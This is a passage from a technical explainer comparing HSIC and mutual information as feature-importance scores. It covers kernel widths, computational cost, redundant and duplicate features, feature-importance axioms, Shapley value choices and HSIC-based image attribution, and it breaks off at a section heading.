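A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average of bumps. With a characteristic kernel for each variable, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic. *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (Liu and Ruan, 2024) gives the linear kernel as an example of one that is not, and that kernel misses the dependence in the three-row example.

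The guarantee concerns only whether HSIC is exactly zero. A strong dependence can still have a tiny HSIC if it varies over distances much smaller than the kernel's width. Suppose the feature and the output are both wind directions, with a joint density proportional to $1 + \sin(mx)\sin(mq)$ for a positive whole number $m$. Increasing $m$ repeats the same pattern more often around the compass but leaves MI unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel of width one radian, wrapped around the circle, HSIC is proportional to $e^{-m^2}$. Going from $m = 1$ to $m = 3$ divides HSIC by about 3,000, which would probably make the dependence undetectable in a real sample.

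A narrower kernel picks up finer patterns but makes almost every pair of rows look unrelated, which increases the noise. The most common compromise, the median rule, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between two rows. For normally distributed data this is about 0.95 standard deviations. De Lozzo and Marrel instead put the variance into the kernel without the factor of 2, which gives a width of 0.71 standard deviations. Both choices are conventions, and an analyst can halve and double the width to check whether a ranking depends on it.

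The median rule, which sets the kernel width from the median distance between pairs of values, fails for a rare yes/no feature. If the feature is "yes" in 10% of rows, 82% of pairs have equal values, so the median distance is zero and the kernel is undefined. A fixed width avoids this, and so does a categorical kernel, which only records whether two values are equal.

The rule can also fail when one kernel has to cover many features. In *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) studied the model $Q = \sum_d X_d/d$ with independent standard normal inputs and 5,000 samples. They divided each input's HSIC by the HSIC of all inputs together. The resulting ranking agreed with the Sobol' indices for 5 or 15 inputs, but with 50 inputs every score was close to zero, even though the first input accounts for over 60% of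 the output's variance.

The median rule works poorly for the joint kernel, which is a product of 50 factors. Under this rule, a row's similarity to itself averages more than 80 million in this model, while its similarity to any other row averages 1, so the matrix contains almost no usable information about which rows resemble each other. Larsen and Alexanderian propose the width $\sigma_d^2 = p\,\mathbb{E}[X_d^2]$ for $p$ centred inputs, which keeps the average self-similarity below 3. The median rule remains reasonable for a score between one feature and one output, because that score doesn't use the product.

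### Cost

Both matrices have $N^2$ entries, where $N$ is the number of rows in the data, so time and memory grow with the square of $N$. In double precision, each matrix takes 200 megabytes at 5,000 rows and 80 gigabytes at 100,000 rows. Larsen and Alexanderian avoid storing the full matrices by computing one column of each at a time, but the number of operations still grows as $N^2$.

Random features also reduce the number of operations, which then grows in proportion to $N$. The analyst replaces each Gaussian kernel with a few hundred random cosine functions, computes the ordinary covariance matrix between the two sets, and adds up its squared entries. This is the operator definition of HSIC with a finite number of functions. A subsample is often enough, because the error of the estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. In De Lozzo and Marrel's experiments, estimates from 1,000 model runs varied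 negligibly between repetitions.

### Why raw values are hard to compare

An HSIC of 0.05 means little by itself, because the value depends on the kernel, its width and the scale of the data. For example, suppose temperature in Celsius has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a correlation of 0.9 with a standardised forecast, and both are Gaussian. With all widths fixed at 1, their HSIC is 0.013. Converting the temperature to Fahrenheit lowers it to 0.007, because the same width now covers a smaller temperature difference. The median rule prevents this by rescaling the width with the data. It doesn't help with nonlinear changes, such as taking the logarithm of a price, because they alter the relative distances between rows.

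Da Veiga's remedy is a normalised index, which has the same form as a squared correlation:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X_i,Q) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,Q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,X_i)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Q,Q)}}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and with linear kernels it equals the squared correlation. In the three-row example it is 0.26. With suitable kernels built from distances, it becomes the squared distance correlation, which statisticians developed separately and which needs no kernel width.

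Normalising does not remove the influence of the width, however. For two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the exact values are:

| Width of both kernels | HSIC | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.000076 | 0.81 |

At large widths the Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one, so the index approaches $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At small widths the index mostly reflects whether the two variables match in fine detail.

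Larsen and Alexanderian, in their paper on correlated inputs, also object that the index does not scale all features by the same quantity, because its denominator contains $\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,X_i)$, which differs between features. They prefer to divide every score by the HSIC of all inputs together, and they modify the kernels so that these shares stay between 0 and 1. They also define a total index that takes the other inputs into account.

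### A screening experiment

Engineers adopted HSIC largely to save simulation runs. Estimating Sobol' indices can take thousands of runs, and more inputs require more runs. HSIC can score every input from the same modest sample, which makes it useful for screening (separating influential inputs from the rest).

Da Veiga tested this on a function due to Morris and colleagues. It has 30 inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, but the output depends on only five of them, through their sum and their products. He ran the function 50 times, computed the scores, and repeated the experiment 100 times. HSIC separated the five influential inputs from the other 25 perfectly. First-order Sobol' indices ranked the five highest on average, but in many repetitions they did not distinguish some of the five from inputs with no effect. Indices based on density ratios, the family that includes MI, failed completely.

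Da Veiga did not run a nearest-neighbour estimator such as KSG, so the failure may be due more to the difficulty of estimating densities from 50 points than to MI itself. The inputs were also independent, so the test could not show how HSIC treats redundant features. His more realistic test used a simulation of strontium-90 leaking from a radioactive waste store, with 20 uncertain inputs. From 50 runs, HSIC identified the same influential inputs that an earlier study had found from 300.

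HSIC can also detect an input that changes only the spread of the output. In the Ishigami function,

$$Q = \big(1 + 0.1\,X_3^4\big)\sin X_1 + 5\sin^2 X_2,$$

the average output is the same for every value of $X_3$, so the first-order Sobol' index of $X_3$ is zero. But a large $X_3$ spreads the outputs out, and HSIC detected this from 200 runs. It does not reveal that $X_3$ works only through an interaction with $X_1$. That may be why *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024), an industrial application of the normalised index, uses it alongside Sobol' indices.

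### MI and HSIC compared

| | MI | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Bits or nats | None; the value depends on kernels and widths |
| Largest value | Infinite for continuous variables | At most 1 with Gaussian kernels |
| Invariance | Any invertible transformation of either variable | Shifts and reflections; changes of unit if the width follows the data |
| Settings | Number of bins, number of neighbours, or a model | Kernel and width |
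| Estimation | No estimator is good in all cases | One simple formula, with error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Cost for one feature | Close to $N$ steps for binning or KSG with a grid | $N^2$ steps, or close to $N$ with approximations |

HSIC and MI are related. In *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) built a "kernel mutual information" from the same kind of covariances as HSIC and proved that, near independence, it is an upper bound on one standard estimate of MI. Da Veiga points to a rescaled version of HSIC that, under some assumptions, doesn't depend on the kernels and equals a variant of MI with squared differences in place of logarithms. To estimate it, the analyst still has to choose a regularisation setting.

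Adding a feature to a group can never lower the group's MI with the output, but it can lower the group's HSIC with the output. In a model used by Liu and Ruan, two features and the output each equal $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the features are independent once the output is known. Suppose one feature agrees with the output 90% of the time and the other 80%. Adding the weaker feature to the stronger one raises MI from 0.53 to 0.64 bits but lowers HSIC, computed with Gaussian kernels of width 1, from 0.120 to 0.106. HSIC falls because rows that match on one feature may differ on the other, which lowers their similarity under the joint kernel. Liu and Ruan prove that, for a wide range of kernels, choosing the group with the highest HSIC can leave out a feature that is necessary to explain the output.

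MI and HSIC can also rank single features differently. Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 daily forecasts, half of them high and half low. A cold-day flag is on for 500 days, and 340 of those have a high forecast. A storm warning is on for only 100 days, but all 100 have a high forecast.

| Feature | MI (bits) | HSIC (width 1) | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 0.096 | 0.0050 | 0.13 |
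| Storm warning | 0.108 | 0.0015 | 0.11 |

MI ranks the storm warning first, while HSIC ranks the cold-day flag first, with or without normalisation. These are exact values for the 1,000 days, so estimation error does not explain the difference. MI gives great weight to certainty, and a storm warning rules out a low forecast. For two yes/no variables, HSIC is proportional to the squared covariance, which is small for the storm warning because there is no warning on 900 of the 1,000 days. An analyst therefore has a reason to prefer MI here when looking for rare conditions that determine the forecast, and HSIC when looking for what affects it on an ordinary day.

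## Does the score fall when two features carry the same information?

Marginal MI and HSIC scores do not fall when a second feature carries the same information as the first. Each calculation uses only one feature and the output, so both features get full credit.

The score $D(X_i,Q)$ depends only on the joint distribution of $X_i$ and $Q$. Suppose we add a column $X_j$ that equals $X_i$ in every row, while the output in every row stays the same. This doesn't change the joint distribution of any existing feature with $Q$, so $X_i$ and all the other features keep their scores. The pair $(X_j,Q)$ has the same distribution as $(X_i,Q)$, so the copy gets the same score as $X_i$. The argument applies to MI, HSIC, squared correlation, and any other formula that takes one feature and the output.

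Two identical columns also get the same score when it is estimated from data, because a program that treats both columns alike puts identical numbers into the same formula, though the tiny noise that KSG adds to break ties can make the two scores differ slightly. If the table contains $k$ copies of the top feature, counting the original, they take the top $k$ places. An analyst who prints the five highest-scoring features of a demand model may therefore see only temperature columns.

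The argument assumes that the output stays fixed, which is true if the model ignores the new column. A retrained model may return different forecasts, and then scores can change, but only because $Q$ has changed. Scores against the label $Y$ don't need this assumption, because adding a column doesn't change the demand the company measured. The argument also assumes that the rows come from the data. If the features were perturbed independently, the copy would no longer match the original.

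HSIC with fixed kernel widths is an exception if the copy is in different units, because its score depends on the units, as in the earlier conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The difference in scores is unrelated to redundancy, since the copy would have scored higher if Fahrenheit had been the original column.

Some analysts report each score as a percentage of the total, and these percentages do fall when a duplicate is added. If temperature and wind have equal scores in the model that adds them, each has 50% when there is one temperature column. After the Fahrenheit column is added, each of the three columns has 33%. Wind's percentage falls as much as Celsius's, even though wind has no duplicate, and temperature's combined share rises from 50% to 67%.

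A noisy proxy usually scores lower than the original feature, but the reduction reflects the noise. If $X_j$ is redundant given $X_i$, the data processing inequality implies $I(X_j;Q) \le I(X_i;Q)$. Redundancy therefore limits the MI of $X_j$ to at most that of $X_i$, but does not reduce it below that limit.

### The same scores with and without redundancy

The pattern of scores does not reveal redundancy either. In Guyon and Elisseeff's classification problems, the marginal scores were the same whether redundancy was complete or absent. The following example gives exact amounts of information and adds a case of synergy. Let $B_1, B_2, C_1$ and $C_2$ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $C_1 \oplus C_2$ be 1 when $C_1$ and $C_2$ differ and 0 otherwise.

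| Case | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Q$ | MI of each feature with $Q$ | MI of both together with $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | $B_1$ | $B_1$ | $B_1$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Separate parts | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $(B_1, B_2)$ | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Synergy | $(B_1, C_1)$ | $(B_2, C_2)$ | $(B_1, B_2, C_1 \oplus C_2)$ | 1 bit | 3 bits |

When the features are copies, either one determines the output and the other adds no information. When they carry separate parts, each determines half of the output. In the synergy case, knowing $X_1$ determines the first entry of the output but leaves the other two at even odds, so the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2. Knowing both features determines all three entries, including the one that neither feature gives any information about on its own.

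The MI scores are $(1, 1)$ both for copies and for separate parts, so no rule that uses only these scores can judge redundancy correctly in both cases. The scores imply only that the two features together carry at least 1 bit about the output. The only upper limit on what they carry together is the output's entropy.

HSIC does differ between these cases. With kernels that record only whether two values are equal, each feature scores 0.25 in the copies case, 0.125 for separate parts and 0.031 for synergy. But the outputs have two, four and eight possible values respectively, and HSIC with these kernels shrinks when the same probability is spread over more combinations. We can remove that difference by putting a redundant pair and a non-redundant pair into a single model.

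Suppose the model returns $Q = B_1 + B_2$ and the table has three columns: $B_1$, a copy of $B_1$, and $B_2$. The sum is symmetric in the two bits, so $(B_1,Q)$ and $(B_2,Q)$ have the same joint distribution. Every marginal measure, including HSIC, therefore gives all three columns the same score if it uses the same settings for each. For MI, that score is 0.5 bits. Yet $B_1$ and its copy together carry only 0.5 bits about the output, while $B_1$ and $B_2$ together carry 1.5 bits, the output's whole entropy.

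Adding a table of dependence between the features is not always enough to identify redundancy. It distinguishes copies from separate parts in the coin-flip cases, where the MI between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1 bit for copies and zero for separate parts. But two features can also share a bit that the model ignores, as two sensor logs might share a weekend flag. Let $X_1 = (B_1, S)$, $X_2 = (B_2, S)$ and $Q = (B_1, B_2)$, where $S$ is another independent fair bit. Each feature has 1 bit of MI with the output and 1 bit with the other feature, as the copies do. Together, however, they carry 2 bits about the output, so neither is redundant.

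Battiti's penalty lowers a candidate's score according to its MI with features already chosen, so it would lower the score of $X_2$ equally in both situations. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a calculation that involves $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Q$ together.

### A redundant proxy that outranks a useful feature

The coin flips show that marginal scores can hide redundancy. An example from *MCIR* shows what this does to a ranking. Sengupta and colleagues take independent standard normal variables $X_1$ and $X_3$, build $X_2$ with the proxy formula given earlier, and define the output:

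$$X_2 = \alpha X_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z, \qquad Q = X_1 + 0.5\,X_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise and $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with variance 0.25. We can think of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the accurate and the cheap thermometer from before, and of $X_3$ as wind. The model ignores the cheap thermometer, which is redundant given $X_1$ for every value of $\alpha$.

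Set $\alpha = 0.9$, so that the noise in $X_2$ has variance 0.19. The output has variance $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$. The covariance of $X_2$ with the output is 0.9, so their squared correlation is $0.81/1.5 = 0.54$. Since all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the MI is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.54) = 0.388$ nats. The same steps give the other entries:

| Feature | Squared correlation with $Q$ | MI (nats) | HSIC, linear kernels | HSIC, Gaussian kernels |
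|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (original) | 0.667 | 0.549 | 1 | 0.038 |
| $X_2$ (redundant proxy) | 0.540 | 0.388 | 0.81 | 0.028 |
| $X_3$ (separate contribution) | 0.167 | 0.091 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

The linear-kernel HSIC is the squared covariance. For the last column, the output is rescaled to variance 1 and both kernels have width 1.

The redundant proxy scores well above $X_3$ on all four measures, although $X_3$ is the only feature in the table that contributes something $X_1$ lacks. The proxy's MI is over four times that of $X_3$. These are exact values for the distribution, so a larger sample or a better estimator would not change the order.

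A much less accurate proxy would still outrank $X_3$. The proxy's covariance with the output is $\alpha$ and that of $X_3$ is 0.5, so the proxy ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it shares only a quarter of its variance with $X_1$. Adding more cheap thermometers of the same quality, each with its own noise, would push wind further down the list.

Someone who keeps only the two top-ranked features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, would lose information that $X_3$ provides. $X_1$ and $X_2$ together explain 67% of the variance in the output, the same as $X_1$ alone, whereas $X_1$ and $X_3$ together explain 83%. The MI with the output is 0.549 nats for the top-ranked pair and 0.896 nats for $X_1$ and $X_3$.

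In their February 2026 paper on reliability, Sengupta and colleagues describe MI and HSIC as inflating when $\alpha$ approaches 1. The proxy's MI does rise, from zero to 0.549 nats, and so does the total, but the MI of $X_1$ is 0.549 nats at every value of $\alpha$.

### Do MI and HSIC violate "redundancy-collapse consistency"?

In Proposition 63 of the reliability paper, Sengupta and colleagues also claim that MI and HSIC violate Axiom 2, which they call "redundancy-collapse consistency". The paper contains several versions of this requirement, and whether the claim is true depends on which one we apply.

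Axiom 2 as written compares explanations before and after merging two features. Let $X_j$ be a proxy for $X_i$, built with the same formula as $X_2$ above. There are two ways to get a list of scores without $X_j$.

1. Score all the features, then delete the score of $X_j$.
2. Merge the features first, by deleting the column $X_j$ and multiplying $X_i$ by $1+\alpha$ to make up for the loss. Then score the features that remain.

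An explanation method satisfies the axiom if the two lists become equal as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The axiom is written for explanations of single inputs, but it also applies to a global list. In the Gaussian example with the output held fixed, the first procedure gives MI scores of 0.549 for $X_1$ and 0.091 for $X_3$. The second multiplies $X_1$ by 1.9, which leaves its MI unchanged, so the two lists agree exactly for every $\alpha$, not only in the limit. HSIC also satisfies the axiom if the kernel width follows the scale of the data. Linear-kernel HSIC does not, since the score of $X_1$ rises from 1 to $1.9^2 = 3.61$, but multiplying a column by 1.9 would change its score by the same factor in a table without duplicates.

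The model's output should stay fixed, because otherwise the scores could change for reasons unrelated to how the measure treats duplicates. For a model that adds the two copies with equal weights, multiplying the remaining copy by $1+\alpha$ preserves the output as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is presumably why the factor is there. A model that ignores the proxy would return different forecasts for the enlarged column.

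Sengupta and colleagues reach the same result in footnote 18 of their paper. They say that MI and HSIC are sensitive to redundancy before merging but "invariant under the collapse operation", and so score perfectly on the index that is supposed to measure this axiom. The footnote is hard to reconcile with Proposition 63.

The proposition makes sense if "collapse" means something stronger. The paper's table of which methods satisfy which axioms lists MI as failing because marginal dependence "does not collapse redundancy". When the paper describes how MCIR collapses redundancy, it means that the score of a near-duplicate goes to zero. MI and HSIC fail that test because they give a near-duplicate a score close to the original feature's.

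Two further versions appear in the appendices. One restates the axiom as a comparison between the explanation of an input and its explanation after a redundant column has replaced one of the features. The other occurs in a proof about Integrated Gradients, a method that scores features by following the model's gradients from a reference input. There, equal scores for duplicates count as enough. The versions disagree about MI and HSIC, and also about the obvious alternative, a rule that gives each of two duplicates a score of zero because the other already supplies its information:

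| Requirement as $\alpha$ approaches 1 | MI and HSIC | A rule that gives both duplicates zero |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the duplicates leaves the remaining scores unchanged | Met, if the output is fixed and HSIC's width follows the data | Not met: the survivor's score rises from zero |
| Duplicates get equal scores | Met | Met |
| Replacing an irrelevant column with a copy changes no score | Not met: the copy's score rises from zero | Not met: the original's score falls to zero |
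| A duplicate's score goes to zero | Not met | Met |

The first row is Axiom 2 as written, and the marginal scores do better on it than the rule that discounts duplicates. The last row also conflicts with the second unless both duplicates get zero, but then the explanation leaves out temperature even though the model depends on it.

A method can avoid giving both duplicates a score of zero by choosing one as the representative and giving zero only to the other. But in *MCIR*, Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that statistical dependence alone cannot identify the original among exact duplicates. Choosing the representative requires an ordering of the features or knowledge from outside the data.

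MI and HSIC are consistent when duplicate features are merged, but they do not lower a feature's score for having a duplicate. Calling this a defect requires a further argument that duplicates should score lower.

### What duplicates deserve

The best defence of giving redundant features full credit comes from research on explaining natural phenomena. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) consider a scientist looking for genes related to a disease. Some genes have highly correlated expression and carry the same information about the disease. Catav and colleagues argue that these genes are equally important to the scientist, and that measuring one should not make another look irrelevant.

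They support this with a small example in which three fair yes/no features determine a target. The target is "yes" when $f_1$ is "yes" and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is "yes". Shapley values, which divide the total information among the features, give $f_1$ a score of 0.65 and the others 0.15 each. Adding three copies of $f_1$ lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the scores of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18 each, so the most important feature ranks last.

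If the features were proteins in a blood sample, a scientist who measured many proteins related to a suspected mechanism would get lower scores for those proteins. Marginal MI avoids this, giving $f_1$ about 0.55 bits and the others about 0.05 each, no matter how many copies the table contains.

Catav and colleagues derive their own score from three axioms. Let $\nu(S)$ be the predictive value of a set of features $S$, for example its mutual information with the label.

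- **Marginal contribution.** A feature's score is at least the amount by which $\nu$ increases when the feature joins all the others.
- **Elimination.** Removing other features from the table can never raise a feature's score.
- **Minimalism.** Among all scores that satisfy the other two axioms, the method uses the smallest.

They prove that only one score satisfies all three: the largest increase that the feature produces when it joins any set of other features,

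$$I_\nu(f) = \max_{S}\big[\nu(S \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S)\big].$$

Duplicating a feature does not change this score, called MCI, for any feature. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* also holds that, when the goal is to explain data, duplicating a feature should not change the importance of that feature or any other.

Marginal MI satisfies the elimination axiom because removing other features leaves it unchanged. Duplicates don't affect it for the same reason. It violates the marginal contribution axiom when features work together. In the staircase light example, each switch scores zero, although adding either switch to the other provides one bit of information about the light.

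MCI fixes that fault but still doesn't reveal redundancy. In the coin-flip cases, with MI as $\nu$, it gives $(1,1)$ for both copies and separate parts, and $(2,2)$ for synergy. In the Gaussian example, it gives about 0.80 nats to $X_1$, 0.52 to the proxy and 0.35 to wind ($X_3$), so the redundant proxy still outranks wind. The theory deliberately gives duplicates full credit, so anyone who accepts its axioms has to accept such rankings.

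Catav and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this defence, which is that their axioms concern phenomena rather than models. They write that an engineer who wants to understand a particular model would consider only the genes that the model uses. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) likewise assigns the three axioms to the "global-data" setting. The axioms support full credit in scores against the label $Y$, but extending them to the output $Q$ requires a separate reason.

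There is reason to give a redundant feature a nonzero score when the output itself is under study. Suppose an auditor asks whether a lender's decisions differ between two ethnic groups. Ethnicity may be redundant given income and postcode, and the model may never have received it. The decisions still depend statistically on ethnicity when we don't condition on the other features, and a score of zero would hide this from the auditor.

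The case against giving redundant features full credit is that readers use the list as a whole. To show which features hold unique information, *MCIR* proposes crediting a feature only with what it adds to a few related features. In a two-feature summary, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are more useful than two thermometers. Marginal scores also cannot be added up to measure the information that features carry together. Ten copies of one fair bit score 10 bits in total but jointly carry only one.

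A drawback of crediting a feature only for what it adds is that its credit depends on which other features someone chose to measure. In the Gaussian example, adding the cheap thermometer reduces the accurate one's credit from 0.549 to 0.161 nats, even though the model and its forecasts do not change. As the cheap thermometer improves, the accurate one's credit falls towards zero.

The disagreement is about which part of the explanation should stay fixed when a feature is added. Under full credit, each feature's score doesn't depend on the other features, but its rank and the total do. The scientist with many related proteins sees a high score for each of them, and they fill the first page of the ranking. Sengupta and colleagues accept that marginal and conditional scores measure different things, and on that point their view is compatible with that of Catav and colleagues. Full credit is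 correct for finding which features carry information about the output, but wrong for finding which features are needed.

An analyst who knows which columns are duplicates can avoid much of the problem by scoring them as one group. Celsius and Fahrenheit together have the same MI as either alone, so temperature appears once in the ranking with its full score. But the analyst needs to know the duplicates beforehand, because the analyst can't identify them from the marginal scores.

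## Does the score show which features the model uses?

A model uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the output for at least some inputs. Marginal MI and HSIC do not measure this. On real data, a feature that the model ignores can score high because it is correlated with one that the model uses, and a feature that the model uses can score zero because its effect appears only in combination with others. Sampling each feature independently corrects the first error, but it also lowers the scores of duplicates and still misses some combined effects.

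### High scores for features the model ignores

Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. Changing $X_2$ never changes the output, yet the MI between $X_2$ and the output is 0.83 nats.

A feature the model ignores can even score as high as the one it uses. In an example from *RelShap* (2026), $X_1$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and $X_2$ is half of $X_1$, rounded up. One of the example's linear models returns $X_2$ and ignores $X_1$. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, each feature has 2 bits of mutual information with the output, which is the output's whole entropy.

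Both scores correctly measure dependence, but it is a mistake to read them as measures of use. Perturbing the features independently avoids this mistake. If the model ignores a feature, its output is a function of the other features alone. When those are sampled independently of the ignored feature, the output is independent of it too, and both MI and HSIC are zero. In the example, the postcode's score falls from 2 bits to zero, while the district's stays at 2 bits. However, 24 of the 32 equally likely combinations of postcode and district that this sampling produces do not exist in reality.

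Independent perturbation also requires running the model on new rows. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from a table of inputs and predictions, without access to the model. It states that in this setting an explanation of the model's own behaviour is "simply unavailable" and only an explanation that follows the data is possible.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued over the same choice for Shapley values. To compute them for one prediction, a program reveals the feature values one at a time and records how much the model's expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. At each step, the program fills in the unrevealed features, either with values that fit the revealed ones, which preserves correlations, or with values drawn without regard to them.

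For $f(x) = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9, take the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0 if the calculation ignores the correlation, and 0.55 and 0.45 if it preserves it, because revealing $X_2$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9. Shapley values that preserve the correlation therefore divide the credit between correlated features, while marginal MI and HSIC give each feature full credit. When computed on rows from the data, all three methods give $X_2$ a nonzero score, although the model does not use it.

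Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither way of filling in features is right in general. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Shapley values that ignored correlations gave body mass index no importance, but those that preserved correlations gave it some, because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

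They argued for being true to the model with the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the ranking that ignored correlations. But this result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a Shapley value that ignores correlations is exactly the change in the log odds from setting the feature to its average. The ranking therefore already orders features by the effect that the test measures.

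Chen and colleagues' example of being true to the data was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene-expression data but simulated the drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. They found more of the 40 genes with Shapley values that preserved correlations than with Shapley values that ignored them. But they could get a similar benefit while ignoring correlations if they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. That took seconds, while preparing the Shapley values that preserved correlations took six hours. So preserving correlations helped partly because it made up for the Lasso ignoring correlated features.

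Later work has mostly kept the distinction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two as answers to different questions: how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to another value, and how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. It also describes a continuing disagreement. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring correlations for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend accounting for them in risk management, because the model's behaviour on impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores.

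With the electricity company's duplicate columns, one model could read only Celsius, another only Fahrenheit, and a third could average the two after converting the units. All three return the same forecast for every real row, so scores computed from real rows cannot distinguish them. If the analyst samples the columns independently, their squared correlations with the output are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the three models, in that order. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the Fahrenheit sensor breaks needs to know which columns the model reads, but a manager who only wants to know whether temperature matters does not.

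Which of two redundant features a model uses may depend on chance during training. According to a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), conditional Shapley values do not give a stable ranking of two collinear features with equal effects. In one of the paper's simulations, the coefficients of two such features differed by 0.10. Their ranking flipped at a rate of 0.48 with ordinary Shapley values and 0.34 with the interventional mode of the shap software package. The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem because the software only approximates the theoretical values.

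### The HSIC attribution method

Novello and colleagues apply independent perturbation to image classifiers and score the result with HSIC.

1. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches.
2. Draw about 1,500 random masks. Each patch has an even chance of staying visible, independently of the other patches.
3. For each mask, paint the hidden patches black, run the model and record its score for the class of interest.
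4. For each patch, compute the HSIC between its on-off values and the recorded scores.
5. Interpolate between the 49 results to get a smooth heat map.

The output kernel is Gaussian, with its width set by the median rule. The patch kernel $k_0$ is $\tfrac12$ when two masks both show the patch or both hide it, and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. With this kernel, a patch's HSIC is one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions of the model's score with the patch visible and with it hidden. A patch therefore has a high HSIC if showing it shifts the class score or makes it more variable.

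This kernel also separates interactions from individual effects. For patches $i$ and $j$ together, the method adds 1 to each kernel and multiplies them:

$$(1 + k_0^{(i)})(1 + k_0^{(j)}) = 1 + k_0^{(i)} + k_0^{(j)} + k_0^{(i)}k_0^{(j)}.$$

HSIC adds up over the terms of a kernel, and the constant 1 contributes nothing. The second and third terms give the individual scores of the patches, so subtracting those from the pair's HSIC leaves only the interaction:

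$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{i \times j} = \mathrm{HSIC}\big((M_i, M_j), Q\big) - \mathrm{HSIC}(M_i, Q) - \mathrm{HSIC}(M_j, Q),$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the 8.2 of the highest single patch, around the eye and forehead. Novello and colleagues chose such pictures by hand, since not every image has strong interactions.

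They tested the method in 2022 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The deletion test blacks out patches from the highest-scoring to the lowest and averages the model's class score along the way, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a black image and reveals patches in the same order, so higher is better. These are the results for the network ResNet50, with two other methods that also use random masks:

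| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol' indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |

Among the methods that need no access to the network's internals, HSIC had the best deletion score on all four networks and RISE had the best insertion score. Novello and colleagues attribute the split to deletion favouring sharp heat maps and insertion favouring diffuse ones. When they refined the HSIC grid from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 on another network, MobileNetV2, the deletion score improved from 0.101 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.414 to 0.340. A method's ranking therefore depends partly on its grid. Both tests also black out patches, as HSIC does, so they cannot reveal errors caused by the black patches.

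HSIC also explained object detections in 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE. This speed advantage was clearer than any advantage in explanation quality, because HSIC scored better on insertion but worse on deletion.

The method is now part of Xplique, an open-source explanation library. The documentation, DEEL-AI's *Hsic Attribution Method*, recommends a 7 × 7 grid and 1,500 masks for the most faithful results. With its default 8 × 8 grid and 500 masks, the software estimates more scores from fewer model runs.

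Researchers also use HSIC to check other explanation methods. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared people's clicks on images with RISE heat maps and then repeated the analysis with HSIC. The peaks of the HSIC maps fell in high-scoring parts of the RISE maps. The two methods' rankings of six vision models had a correlation of 0.71, but with so few models this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.11$). Since both methods use random masks, their agreement is only weak evidence that masking is a good way to explain a model.

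HSIC is no longer the most faithful attribution method. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, include it as a baseline and describe methods of its kind as only moderately faithful. The leading methods search for a good set of image regions. A greedy search adds one region at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the model's score when combined with those already chosen. In their experiments with 64 regions, the greedy search needed about 4,000 model runs.

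### Duplicates lose credit under masking

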